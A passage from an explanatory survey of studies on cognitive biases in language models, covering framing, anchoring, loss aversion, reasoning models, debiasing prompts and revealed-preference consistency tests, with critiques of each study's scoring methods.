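| Saving $5 on a cheap or dear item | 81 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
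| Known or unknown urn | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| $100 now or $110 a day later | 0 | 100 | 100 | 93 |

The question about very small probabilities is an exception to the trend. It offers a choice between $5 for sure and a 1 in 1,000 chance of $5,000, then a choice between a sure loss of $5 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $5,000. People tend to gamble for the large prize but accept the small loss to avoid risking the large one, which is why they buy both lottery tickets and insurance. None of the four models ever answered this way. GPT-4 gave the rational answer 92 times in 100, while every answer from Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro was neither rational nor human-like.

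The even bet is a different kind of test because it involves a single answer, so it can't reveal a contradiction between answers. Refusing the bet breaks no rule, but it counts as irrational because it implies implausibly extreme caution. Someone with wealth W and logarithmic utility, a common way to model moderate dislike of risk, accepts if (W + 110)(W − 100) > W², which holds whenever W is above $1,100. Refusing at ordinary levels of wealth therefore suggests loss aversion, with the chooser weighing the loss by itself, apart from what they own.

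There is also less evidence than the number of answers suggests. Most entries in the table are 0 or 100, so asking a model the same question 100 times adds little to asking it once. The comparison of older and newer models on preferences covers eight models and six questions. The error estimates account for similarity among answers to the same question, but such corrections are unreliable with only six questions.

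Another weakness of the comparison by size is that Bini and colleagues treat GPT-4o as the small version of GPT-4, although OpenAI has not published the size of either. GPT-4o came out a year later and did slightly better on a standard exam benchmark, so it is arguably the more advanced of the two.

### Forecasts and stock charts

Two further tasks tested whether the split holds outside short puzzles. In the first, the model looks at a chart of 40 past values and forecasts the next ones. Each value follows the rule

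x_t = ρ·x_(t−1) + ε_t

where ε_t is random noise and ρ, the persistence, is the share of each value that carries over to the next. If ρ is 0.4 and the last value was 50, the best forecast for the next one is 20. People typically forecast something higher, as if ρ were larger than it is. Bini and colleagues generated 600 such series, with ρ between 0 and 1, and worked out from each model's forecasts what value of ρ they implied.

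One-step-ahead forecasts from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro implied a ρ close to the true value. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash overestimated ρ, as people do, especially when the true value was low. The series were new and random, so the larger models could not have memorized the answers.

The three larger models' advantage did not extend to longer forecasts. With ρ at 0.4, a value of 50 should have almost no effect five steps later, since 0.4⁵ is about 0.01, but at that distance these models also overestimated persistence. Giving them the formula behind the series made even their one-step forecasts worse, although the same information had not changed people's forecasts in the original experiment.

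In the second task, which concerned preferences, the models saw price charts of 1,000 real stocks and decided how much of 1,000 units of money to invest in each. In the original experiment, people invested more when the most eye-catching days on the chart were good ones. Bini and colleagues conclude that larger models depend more on this "visual salience" and are therefore more human-like.

Their regression only partly supports this conclusion. The effect of salience increased with model size in all three families tested, though not significantly for OpenAI's. But it was negative in the smaller models and rose only to about zero in GPT-4 (−0.002) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (−0.008). Only Claude 3 Opus (0.017) put more money into stocks with eye-catching gains. The regression also includes the value that prospect theory would assign to each stock's past returns, another measure of human-like preference.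 GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus relied on this value less than their smaller versions did, so by this measure they invested less like people.

### Why preferences and beliefs might diverge

Bini and colleagues suspect that human ratings make models' preferences more human-like. They also suggest that more data and computing capacity may help models find the correct answer to statistical questions. Both conjectures are untested. The one about ratings fits the evidence that instruction tuning can add biases, but all twelve models, including the older ones, had some training on human feedback. It also doesn't easily explain why a large and a small model of the same generation would differ, unless the larger one learns more from the same ratings.

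Memory could produce both trends even if models learn tastes and facts in the same way, because the prompts closely follow published problems. Textbooks give the correct answer to the two-hospitals problem, but the two-urns problem has no such answer, so they mostly describe what people choose. A larger model that remembers more of both discussions would look more rational about beliefs and more human-like about preferences. The forecasting results are evidence that memory is not the whole explanation, but no comparable test with new material supports the trend for preferences as clearly.

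### What larger surveys find

Malberg and colleagues tested far more biases and found no clear relation between bias and model size. From a list of 188 biases, they chose the 30 that appeared most often in research on management decisions. GPT-4o wrote the details of the 30,000 tests, and the researchers checked 300 by hand and found flaws in three. Each of the 30 biases appeared in at least some of the 20 models.

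Their score compares the answer without the biasing detail, a₁, with the answer that includes it, a₂. Leaving out a constant, and with one reference point y for both answers, it is

m = (|a₁ − y| − |a₂ − y|) / max(|a₁ − y|, |a₂ − y|)

Suppose the reference point y is 90%. A model that moves from 20% to 90% and one that moves from 80% to 90% both score 1, because the score measures how completely an answer moved to y, not how far. It can therefore miss a tendency of larger models to shift less. An average over 30 biases can also hide opposite trends in preferences and beliefs, so the lack of a relation with model size does not contradict Bini and colleagues.

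Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, report that larger models tend to be less biased. They worked with psychologists to write 220 scenarios covering eight biases. Each scenario had 25 variants at five levels of detail, which made 27,500 prompts. They collected 2.8 million answers from 45 models, and the share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% to 57.3%.

The paper is unclear about how much size helps. The abstract states that having more than 32 billion parameters can reduce bias "in 39.5% of cases", while the introduction gives 39.5% as the largest reduction in bias. If the abstract is right, size made no difference or increased bias in most cases. Larger models also weren't always less biased than smaller ones. Microsoft's Phi-4 avoided the biased answer 74% of the time, compared with 57% for the smaller, older Phi-3.5-mini and 71% for the larger QwQ-32B-preview.

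Some of what Knipper and colleagues count as bias is a matter of preference. One of their examples offers 100 coins for certain, or an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. They class the safe choice as biased because the gamble is worth 150 coins on average, but someone who dislikes risk can choose the safe option without being inconsistent. Other examples do involve a mistake, such as a patient choosing a surgeon with an 83% success rate over a better one with an 11% death rate because the success rate sounds better.

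The finance researchers Javad Keshavarz, Cayman Seagraves and Stace Sirmans compared newer models with older ones, rather than larger with smaller. According to LeCompte, in *AIs Only Human?*, their January 2026 paper covers 48 models and 11 biases in investment decisions, with 25 pairs of prompts for each bias. Schmitt (2026), in *Testing how AI makes investment-related decisions*, describes two of the tests. In one, the prompt said either that a bond had a 90% chance of keeping its investment-grade rating or that it had a 10% chance of losing it, and the models were much more likely to recommend the bond when they read the positive version. In the other, the prompt contained everything needed to value a stock, plus its price of $50 a year earlier, and the old price influenced the models' valuations.

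Newer models were less prone to framing and anchoring in these tests but showed much stronger loss aversion. The anchoring and loss aversion results match the split between beliefs and preferences. Framing fits it less well, because three of the four largest models in Bini and colleagues' study showed the full framing effect when the same money appeared as a gain and as a loss. The bond question may be easier to answer consistently, because it only requires recognizing that 90% and 10% state the same fact, whereas the 1979 gambles also involve an attitude to risk.

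Some other evidence supports this. In a talk, Clifton Green reported that models' stock forecasts hardly change whether they forecast returns or prices, whereas people are more optimistic when they forecast returns (notes published by Princeton, 2026). However, *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found framing effects on risky choices even in reasoning models, and the effects were far larger in military scenarios than in civilian ones. EconoTimes' *CFA Study Finds Prompt Framing Alters Some AI Investment Scores* describes a September 2026 study in which framing also affected some financial assessments by nine OpenAI models, most strongly those about falls in an investment's value and about keeping clients.

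### Telling a model to be rational

An instruction might remove these biases if they are habits of response. Bini and colleagues added one sentence telling the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility, which means weighting the utility of each outcome by its probability. The share of rational answers rose by 4.3 percentage points on questions about preferences and 3.3 points on questions about beliefs. When the sentence described an ordinary retail investor instead, the share on preference questions fell by 3.9 points.

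The sentence about the rational investor also made models 11 points more likely to label their reasoning as analytical. Bini and colleagues treat this as part of how the instruction works. But the models wrote the label after the choice, so it may only describe an answer they had already given.

More detailed help did not work. On three questions about gambles, Bini and colleagues added a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility, which made no significant difference. They then replaced it with a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and a warning to avoid the mistakes it described. Compared with the single sentence, this cut rational answers by 29 points and raised human-like answers by 20. They suspect information overload. Another possibility is that describing how people choose makes those choices more likely, despite the warning.

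Knipper and colleagues had more success with prompts that gave more detail about the problem, which reduced most biases, by up to 14.9%. The exception was overattribution, which rose by up to 8.8%. Overattribution is the tendency to explain someone's behaviour by their character rather than their circumstances.

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that the effect of debiasing prompts depended on the type of bias. The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B with prompts meant to counter four groups of biases. The prompts helped most with bias from the order of answers. With ordinary prompts, the models chose the first option in 77% to 79% of opinion questions, against 37% expected by chance. Debiasing prompts raised a measure of independence from position by 40.5%, but accuracy fell by 4.4% on judgement problems, such as anchoring, from Malberg and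 colleagues' collection. Both figures compare a neutral condition with a biased one, so the gain over an ordinary prompt could be smaller than 40.5%.

A model can apply the instruction "ignore the order" to any list. An instruction to avoid anchoring gives less guidance, because the model must also work out what its estimate would have been without the anchor.

Huang and colleagues also tried to correct the models without relying on instructions. They measured how a model's internal activity differed between prompts that encouraged a bias and prompts that discouraged it, then shifted the activity along that difference, away from the biased side, while the model answered. This reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. Llama's performance on 25 other benchmarks barely changed, but Qwen's fell by up to 19 percentage points when the correction targeted judgement biases.

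## Anchoring and framing when a model reasons before it answers

Psychologists often explain anchoring and framing with a dual-process theory, in which people's fast, associative judgements produce the biases and their slower, deliberate judgements can correct them. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which resembles deliberate judgement. If the resemblance is close enough, a model should become less biased the longer it reasons.

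There is some reason to doubt that reasoning before answering reduces anchoring and framing effects. The text a model writes before its answer is not a full record of how it reached that answer. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* cites one study in which models justified answers that depended on cues they never mentioned, and another in which reasoning models mentioned the hints they had used only a minority of the time. Such reasoning could leave a bias in place and add a justification for it.

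### Thirty management problems

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Obada Kraishan) tested the prediction on 30 vignettes from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, five for each of six biases. Each vignette has a control version and a treatment version, and the model picks a numbered option on a 7-point or 11-point scale. Seven models from four families answered every version ten times, which took 12,350 calls in all.

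The design compares each reasoning model with a closely related model that does not reason. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, this is the same model with thinking switched off. Thinking cannot be switched off in DeepSeek-R1 or the thinking version of Qwen3, so the design compares them with the separately trained DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Instruct. The first two comparisons isolate the effect of reasoning better, since only the reasoning differs.

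The bias score for a vignette is

s = k · (mean treatment answer − mean control answer) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of options and k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction that the bias predicts for people. Take the marketing manager from the first section, who chooses a budget share from 11 options running from 0% to 100%. Suppose the model's average choice is option 4.0 (a share of 30%) without an anchor and option 5.6 (46%) after a question that mentions 87%. With k = 1, the score is (5.6 − 4.0) / 10 = 0.16.

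Kraishan compared models by their average absolute scores. In all four families, the reasoning model was slightly more biased on this measure than its counterpart. GPT-5.1, for example, averaged 0.243 with thinking off and 0.299 with it on. The pooled difference was +0.031 (p = .157), meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 16% of the time. The study therefore doesn't show that reasoning makes models more biased, but it is evidence against a large reduction in bias. The 95% interval runs from −0.010 to +0.074, and a fall of 0.010 would be tiny next to average scores of 0.25 to 0.30.

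Longer reasoning did not reliably help either. Kraishan set limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens (the small pieces in which a model writes) on how much each model could think. The models treated these limits very differently, as the average number of tokens per answer shows:

| Limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3, thinking version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
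| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Claude stayed within the limits but never came close to the larger ones. For GPT-5.1, the service that relayed the requests converted all three positive limits to the same effort setting. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 ignored the limits, and 79% of DeepSeek-R1's answers at the 1,024 setting exceeded that limit. The requested limit therefore had little to do with how much three of the four models reasoned, so plotting bias against it would be a poor way to show how bias changes with the amount of reasoning.

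Kraishan used the actual token counts instead and found no model whose bias reliably fell as the counts rose. The best evidence comes from Claude, because its reasoning ranged from nothing to about 800 tokens. Its bias stayed flat across that range. GPT-5.1's bias rose with reasoning in one analysis, but that analysis in effect compared thinking off with thinking on, and a direct paired comparison of those settings found no reliable difference. The results don't cover reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of tokens. They also come from models released in 2025 and from only five vignettes per bias, which is very few for judging any single bias.

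### Biases that run backwards

The scores for the separate biases, averaged over all models and limits, were:

| Bias | What changes between the versions | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | A question mentions a number before the estimate | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 |
| Framing | A success rate becomes a failure rate | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
| Loss aversion | A sure gain and a gamble swap places | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 |
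| Confirmation bias | The manager has already made the decision | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
| Escalation of commitment | Someone else made the earlier decision | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
| Availability | The prompt adds a recent example of the event | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 |

Anchoring scores were positive in all seven models, ranging from +0.11 to +0.20. On the budget question, a score of 0.163 would mean a shift of about 16 percentage points. Scores for framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation were negative in all seven models. After correction for testing six biases at once, only the anchoring and framing results remained statistically significant.

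A framing effect that runs opposite to the usual human one is still a framing effect. "90% of deliveries arrive on time" and "10% of deliveries arrive late" describe the same supplier, so a manager should give the same rating after either sentence. Most people give a higher rating after the first. A model that gives a higher rating after the second depends on the wording just as much, and a supplier who knew this could get a better rating by quoting the percentage of late deliveries. A test that measures only bias in the human direction would miss this effect.

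Kraishan suggests that training on human preferences may have made the models overcorrect for familiar human errors. The minus signs may instead come from the formula. Malberg and colleagues subtract the treatment answer from the control answer, whereas Kraishan does the opposite, and both multiply the result by the k supplied with each vignette.

Suppose a model rates a supplier 5 out of 7 after the positive wording and 3 after the negative wording, which is the usual human framing effect. With k = 1, the benchmark's formula gives (5 − 3) / 5 = +0.40, while the newer formula gives (3 − 5) / 6 = −0.33. The two studies' actual average framing scores were +0.41 and −0.336.

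The paper states that positive scores always indicate the human direction, so Kraishan may have adjusted k to match. But if k stayed as it was in the benchmark, every bias scored as a simple difference would have the wrong sign. Anchoring could be the exception if the benchmark scores it by distance from the anchor, because a move up towards a high anchor is then positive under both formulas. That would produce the pattern in the table, where only anchoring is in the human direction. Neither paper settles whether this happened. Chandramouli and Gernand found strong, ordinary framing effects in six recent models, which is another reason for caution about the reversal.

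This problem does not affect the comparison of reasoning models with their counterparts, because that comparison ignores signs. It has a different weakness in the loss-aversion vignettes. These offer a choice between a sure gain and a gamble with even odds of winning a larger sum or losing some money, and the two options swap places between control and treatment. A model that prefers the gamble both times therefore moves from one end of the answer scale to the other. Kraishan notes that someone who maximised the average payoff would produce a reversed score on these choices, so a consistent and sensible preference can count as a large bias.

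If reasoning made a model's preference firmer, its measured bias would rise. The five loss-aversion vignettes are a sixth of the total, so a rise of about 0.19 on them alone would account for the whole pooled difference of +0.031.

The gamble isn't always the better bet, either. Malberg and colleagues require its prize to be more than twice the sure gain. If the sure gain is 100, and the gamble either wins 250 or loses 100, the gamble is worth only 75 on average. It beats the sure gain only when the prize is more than three times the sure gain. The right choice may therefore have varied among the five vignettes, which could be one reason their scores differed so much.

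### How an anchor changes the probabilities

Anchoring is the most persistent of these biases, and it remained however much the models reasoned. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) measured the probabilities that six small open models assign to possible answers, in order to see what an anchor does before any reasoning begins.

The experiment follows one that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1974. Their participants saw a random number, 10 or 65, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower, and then estimated it. The median estimate was 25% after the low number and 45% after the high one. Valencia-Clavijo wrote five similar questions, for example about Asian or English-speaking countries, because the models may have read about the original. For each question, he computed the probability p_i of every answer from 0% to 100% and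 took the average:

E = Σ i · p_i, for i from 0 to 100

The anchoring effect is the difference in E between the high and the low anchor. This difference can show an anchor's influence even when the most likely answer stays the same. In a hypothetical case, a model gives "20%" a probability of 0.60 and "50%" a probability of 0.40, so E is 32. If a higher anchor changes the probabilities to 0.55 and 0.45, E rises to 33.5, although "20%" is still the most likely answer.

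Most of the shifts were towards the anchor. The median shift across the six models was 7.17 percentage points, compared with 20 for people in the 1974 experiment, though the human figure comes from one question and the models' from five. The shifts were still mostly towards the anchor with other pairs of anchors 55 points apart, from 15 and 70 up to 35 and 90. Llama-2-7B's shifts varied most and were sometimes away from the anchor.

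Valencia-Clavijo also tried to measure how much of the change in estimates came from the anchor itself. He divided the prompt into four parts (the scene, the comparison question, the final question and the anchor), tested all 16 combinations, and averaged the change in the answers' log-probabilities when the anchor was added. The result often did not match the shift in estimates. GPT-Neo-125M usually gave higher estimates after the high anchor than after the low one, but the measured contribution of the high anchor was usually smaller.

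This disagreement can arise because the contribution is an average over all 101 answers. It captures whether the anchor makes percentages in general more likely, but an anchor can favour high percentages over low ones without changing that average. The shifts in E are therefore better evidence of anchoring than the combined score the paper uses to rank the models.

None of the six models is a reasoning model, and the newest dates from early 2024. Their results still show that a number in the prompt can change the probability of every answer before a model writes anything. A reasoning model also reads the anchor before it starts writing, and the anchor stays in the prompt throughout, so it could affect the reasoning as well as the final choice.

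Kraishan tried to reduce anchoring by telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. The anchoring score fell on all five vignettes, but only by 0.015 on average, or about a tenth of the effect. The result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .057), and anchoring did not fall in two of the seven models.

### Gambles, described and remembered

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, report a much better result for reasoning models. They gave 20 models and 360 people in the United States a choice between two gambles, using three pairs:

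| Option A | Option B | Average payoff of A | Average payoff of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.00 | 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Each pair also had a version in which the same amounts were losses. The researchers swapped the order of the options, varied whether the model had to explain its choice, and asked each question ten times. They defined rationality as always choosing the option with the higher average payoff. This is stricter than requiring consistency, because it counts risk aversion as irrational.

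The choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the rational standard closely, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. The correlations were below 0.5 for GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Ge and colleagues call conversational models, and 0.14 for people. None of the models chose much like people. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42 with the human choices.

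Reasoning models also gave nearly the same answers when the order of the options changed, whereas order strongly affected the conversational models. This is good evidence that reasoning models have less position bias on such questions. They chose decisively, so the result is not explained by random picking, which would also be unaffected by order.

The finding on gains and losses is harder to interpret. Ge and colleagues call it framing, but losing 3,500 is a different outcome from winning 3,500, so the two versions do not describe the same options in different words. Their measure counts a chooser as consistent if the preference flips when gains become losses:

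frame consistency = 1 − average of |P(A for gains) − (1 − P(A for losses))|

Someone who always picks the option with the better average payoff passes this test. In the second pair, they take the gamble for gains and the certain option for losses. But someone who takes the sure gain and then gambles to avoid the sure loss, the pattern Kahneman and Tversky found in people, also gets a perfect score. A cautious person who takes the certain option both times scores zero, although those choices don't contradict each other.

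This may explain why people looked much less sensitive to framing than conversational models did, which surprised the researchers. Another reason could be that the researchers treated all 360 people as a single chooser. If half of a group picks A for gains and half picks A for losses, the group scores as perfectly consistent whether or not individuals switched. The reasoning models' score shows that they applied one rule to both gains and losses, but not that they would ignore a change of wording.

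The "DH gap" of the title is the difference between description and history. In the description version, the model reads the odds and the amounts, while in the history version it reads a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option and must infer which is better. Psychologists have found that people choose differently when they learn about a gamble from experience, partly because experience can misrepresent how often rare events occur. For example, a 10% chance of winning 7 pays out twice in 20 tries on average, but about one in eight lists of 20 tries will contain no win (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). The models did not play the gambles themselves, so the history version is only a rough counterpart of the human experiments.

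When the odds had to be worked out from histories instead of read from descriptions, every leading model's choices became less rational and closer to human choices. The change was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and very large for the conversational models. Nearly all the smaller open models also changed a great deal, including those trained to reason. People, by contrast, chose more rationally from histories than from descriptions. So a model that handles stated odds perfectly can do much worse when it must first extract them from a record, as a deployed system would often have to do.

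### Whether training in mathematics makes the difference

To find out what separates conversational models from reasoning models, Ge and colleagues compared open models that come in both versions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like a conversational model, and its mathematical version, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, behaved like a reasoning model. The researchers fitted a simple model of choice to each. One of its parameters measures how consistently the language model picks the option it values more, from 0 (random choice) to a cap of 1,000. The ordinary version scored 57 for gains and 0.01 for losses, so its choices between losses were close to random. The mathematical version scored 1,000 for gains and 403 for losses.

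Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, showed the same difference between their ordinary and thinking versions. Size had a weaker effect, with larger open models generally closer than small ones to both the rational standard and the human choices.

Olmo's developers have also published versions from partway through training. The divide was already visible after the first stage, in which a model learns from example answers, and the later stages changed little. The conversational Olmo began that first stage from the thinking one, so further training on ordinary dialogue seems to have weakened a skill the model already had.

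These results don't separate the effect of knowing mathematics from the effect of using it in the answer. A thinking model usually works through the payoffs before it chooses, whereas a conversational model told to reply with only "A" or "B" cannot write out any calculations. Ge and colleagues asked for explanations in some prompts. A one-sentence explanation made most conversational models more rational, and a mathematical one often helped less. But the prompts asked for the choice "plus" an explanation, and the study did not control which came first, which matters because a calculation cannot improve a choice the model has already written.

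### When there is something to calculate

The two studies seem to reach different conclusions about whether reasoning helps. The difference in tasks is a better explanation than differences between the models, which cannot be the main reason because both studies tested GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. A model that reasons about the gambles can multiply each amount by its probability and compare the results, so the order of the options no longer matters. But no formula gives the right share of a budget for promoting a new phone service. However long the model reasons, it must choose a figure by judgement, and the anchor is one of the few figures in the prompt.

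*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) supports this explanation. It tests framing on questions that do have a computable answer. For example, one version of a question might say that 60% of people belong to group A, where 45% succeed, and 40% belong to group B, where 40% succeed. It then asks for the overall success rate, which is 0.6 × 45% + 0.4 × 40% = 43%. The other version gives the failure rates, 55% and 60%, but still asks for the success rate. When four models answered such questions directly, their estimates differed by 9.22 percentage points on average between the two wordings. When Jhang asked them to do the arithmetic first, the difference was 0.00.

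In an earlier round of the same project, the reasoning model gpt-oss-120b showed no difference between the wordings when asked for a single estimate. Four models that answered without thinking showed differences of 7 to 22 points. (The answers were on unusual scales, such as 0 to 13, which Jhang converted to percentages.)

A procedure that leads to the same answer from either wording reduced the framing difference, but simply writing more before the answer was not enough. Jhang also gave the models a three-line form, with lines for a starting figure, an adjustment for the evidence and a final estimate. This form suits problems about updating a belief, but the group questions only need a weighted average. The form halved the framing difference for Nvidia's Nemotron, from 22 to 11 points, but raised it from 13 to 33 for GPT-4o-mini and from 7 to 18 for Google's Gemma 4.

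A model can apply only part of such a procedure to the framing vignettes in Kraishan's study. It can convert a 10% failure rate into a 90% success rate, but it must still choose whether to rate 90% as a 5 or a 6 out of 7. It also gets only one wording at a time, so it has no earlier rating to match. Some reasoning models may still make the conversion, since Knipper and colleagues found that two reasoning models were less affected by framing than other models.

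Similarly, anchoring seems to depend on whether the model has another way to reach an answer. Jhang asked factual questions with known numerical answers after mentioning a random number 1.5 times too high or too low. On a scale where 1 means that the estimate moved in full proportion to the anchor, Qwen3-8B without thinking scored about 0.95 and gpt-oss-120b 0.04. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, two of the newest models in the study, were also barely affected. They may have known the answers, which would protect them whether or not they reasoned. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that confidence matters more than accuracy, since models can resist an anchor when they are confidently wrong and follow one when they are unsure but right.

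Other studies have found conflicting results on whether reasoning reduces anchoring. Jhang lists two in which reasoning models were less anchored, one of them on price negotiations, and a third in which stronger GPT models stayed anchored even when told to think step by step or to ignore the anchor. Differences in what the models already knew could explain some of the conflict, but nobody has shown that they do.

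Language models are commonly used for grading, which often involves no fact to recall or sum to calculate. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), seven of eight models gave lower scores when the prompt included information about an earlier score. The prompt also presented the task as a revision, so the earlier number may not have caused the whole drop. A developer who wants independent grades would do better to leave the earlier score out of the prompt than to rely on the model's reasoning to counter its influence.

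## Dividing a budget: whether choices fit any utility function

A framing or anchoring test compares two answers. Economists also have a test that checks whether any one utility function could have produced a whole set of choices. For each choice, the chooser gets a budget and a price for each good, and decides how much of each to buy.

### What a purchase reveals

If a shopper buys bundle A when they could have afforded bundle B, economists say that A is revealed preferred to B. The preference is strict if B would have cost less than A, because the shopper could have had B and some money left over. The Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) requires that if A is revealed preferred to B, directly or through a chain of other bundles, then B is not strictly revealed preferred to A.

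This shopper breaks the rule:

| Prices of the two goods | Units bought | Cost | Cost of the bundle bought at the other prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 4 and 1 | 9 | 6 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 and 4 | 9 | 6 |

Each time, the shopper pays 9 for one bundle when the other costs 6. The first purchase implies a strict preference for (4, 1) over (1, 4), and the second implies the reverse, so no utility function can fit both.

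Most real choosers make some inconsistent choices, and researchers measure how inconsistent they are with the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). A purchase counts as a preference for the chosen bundle over another only if the other would have cost at most a share e of what the shopper spent. The index is the highest e at which no contradiction remains, so a chooser who never contradicts themselves scores 1. In the example, the contradiction disappears once e falls below 6/9, so the index is 0.67.

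In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function explains all of them. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that many different functions may fit the same purchases.

### GPT-3.5 with 100 points to spend

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave this test to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model divided 100 points between two goods 25 times, at random prices, and the 25 answers produced one score. Depending on the version, the goods were two risky assets; money today and money in a month; money for the model and money for a stranger; or meat and tomatoes. They ran each version 100 times and gave the same tasks to 347 people in the United States.

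They then changed the presentation in two ways. The standard version stated prices in the form "1 point = X units". One variation used "Y points = 1 unit", which left every budget the same. The other offered eleven ready-made bundles from the budget line. The average scores were:

| | People, standard version | GPT-3.5, standard version | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, eleven bundles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
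| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Self and stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

In the standard version, GPT-3.5 was more consistent than people in all four areas, and 81 to 95 of its 100 runs contained no violations. By contrast, when Chen and colleagues simulated choosers who divided the points at random, 99.9% of them violated GARP.

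The rewording undid most of this. When the task was to divide money between oneself and a stranger, 88% of runs scored below 0.9. GPT-3.5 also nearly stopped responding to prices. The correlation between a good's relative price and the relative amount bought was −0.95 or stronger in every area in the standard version, but ranged from −0.50 to +0.27 after the rewording. People's scores also fell, but by less.

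Chen and colleagues suspect that the model fell back on a common phrase, the "50-50 split", when the format was unfamiliar. This can't be the whole explanation, because always spending half the points on each good never violates GARP, and neither does always buying equal amounts. Misreading the prices could cause more violations. A model that read "2 points = 1 unit" as "1 point = 2 units" would tend to buy more of whichever good was more expensive, like the shopper in the example.

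The drop with eleven bundles is harder to interpret, because a consistent chooser's preferred bundle may not be on the menu. But people also chose from such menus, and their scores again fell less.

### Simple rules that pass the test

A chooser who spends the whole budget on the first good listed, whatever its price, also gets a perfect score. Position bias can therefore make choices look perfectly rational in this test, although it can produce false cycles in paired choices.

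Choices that satisfy GARP can also be foolish. Suppose the goods are two assets, exactly one of which will pay out, with equal odds. A unit of the first costs 2 points and a unit of the second costs 1. Spending all 100 points on the first asset buys an even chance of 50, while spending them on the second buys an even chance of 100. Choosing the first still satisfies GARP, because it fits a utility function that values only the first asset. Economists' usual theories of risk and time, expected utility and exponential discounting, require stronger conditions, which Echenique (2019) sets out in *New Developments in Revealed Preference Theory*. For example, with two equally likely assets, a risk-averse chooser who maximises expected utility never buys more of the more expensive one.

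GPT-3.5 wasn't following this rule, since its purchases in the standard version responded strongly to prices. But it does seem to have followed a simple rule of another kind. Chen and colleagues fitted a utility function to the answers, which amounts to ranking bundles by

U = α · x₁^ρ + (1 − α) · x₂^ρ

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two amounts, α is the weight on the first (or, under risk, on the better outcome), and ρ sets how readily the chooser swaps one good for the other.

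| | α, GPT-3.5 | α, people | ρ, GPT-3.5 | ρ, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.508 | 0.618 | 0.488 | 0.335 |
| Time | 0.504 | 0.513 | 0.466 | 0.981 |
| Self and stranger | 0.512 | 0.735 | 0.520 | 0.330 |
| Food | 0.501 | 0.583 | 0.491 | 0.386 |

All eight of GPT-3.5's parameter values are close to one half. If both parameters were exactly one half, a chooser would spend two thirds of the points on a good that was half the price of the other. GPT-3.5 did roughly this whether the goods were meat and tomatoes or its own money and a stranger's, whereas people gave their own money far more weight. Its high scores are therefore better evidence that it follows a consistent rule for dividing points based on the two prices than that it has tastes for particular things.

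A test with only two goods is also easy. Any longer cycle of preferences comes with a direct conflict between two of the purchases, so the test adds little about transitivity. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2024) used a harder test on 39 models. The "goods" were answers, on a scale from 0 to 5, to five moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. In each of 161 rounds, the model chose from 100 combinations of answers that satisfied a constraint, so changing one answer limited the others.

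None of the 39 models satisfied GARP. Seven were more consistent than 95% of simulated choosers who picked at random from the same menus. Chance alone would produce about two such models. The seven included a version of GPT-4 and the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, so consistency here did not depend on scale. Seror drew the combinations at random, so some violations may again come from missing options. The test is still much more demanding than asking models to divide points between meat and tomatoes.

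### Gambles built to provoke cycles

Experimenters who search directly for cycles need to separate cyclic preferences from noise. A model that has no preference among three options and picks at random from each pair will produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular.

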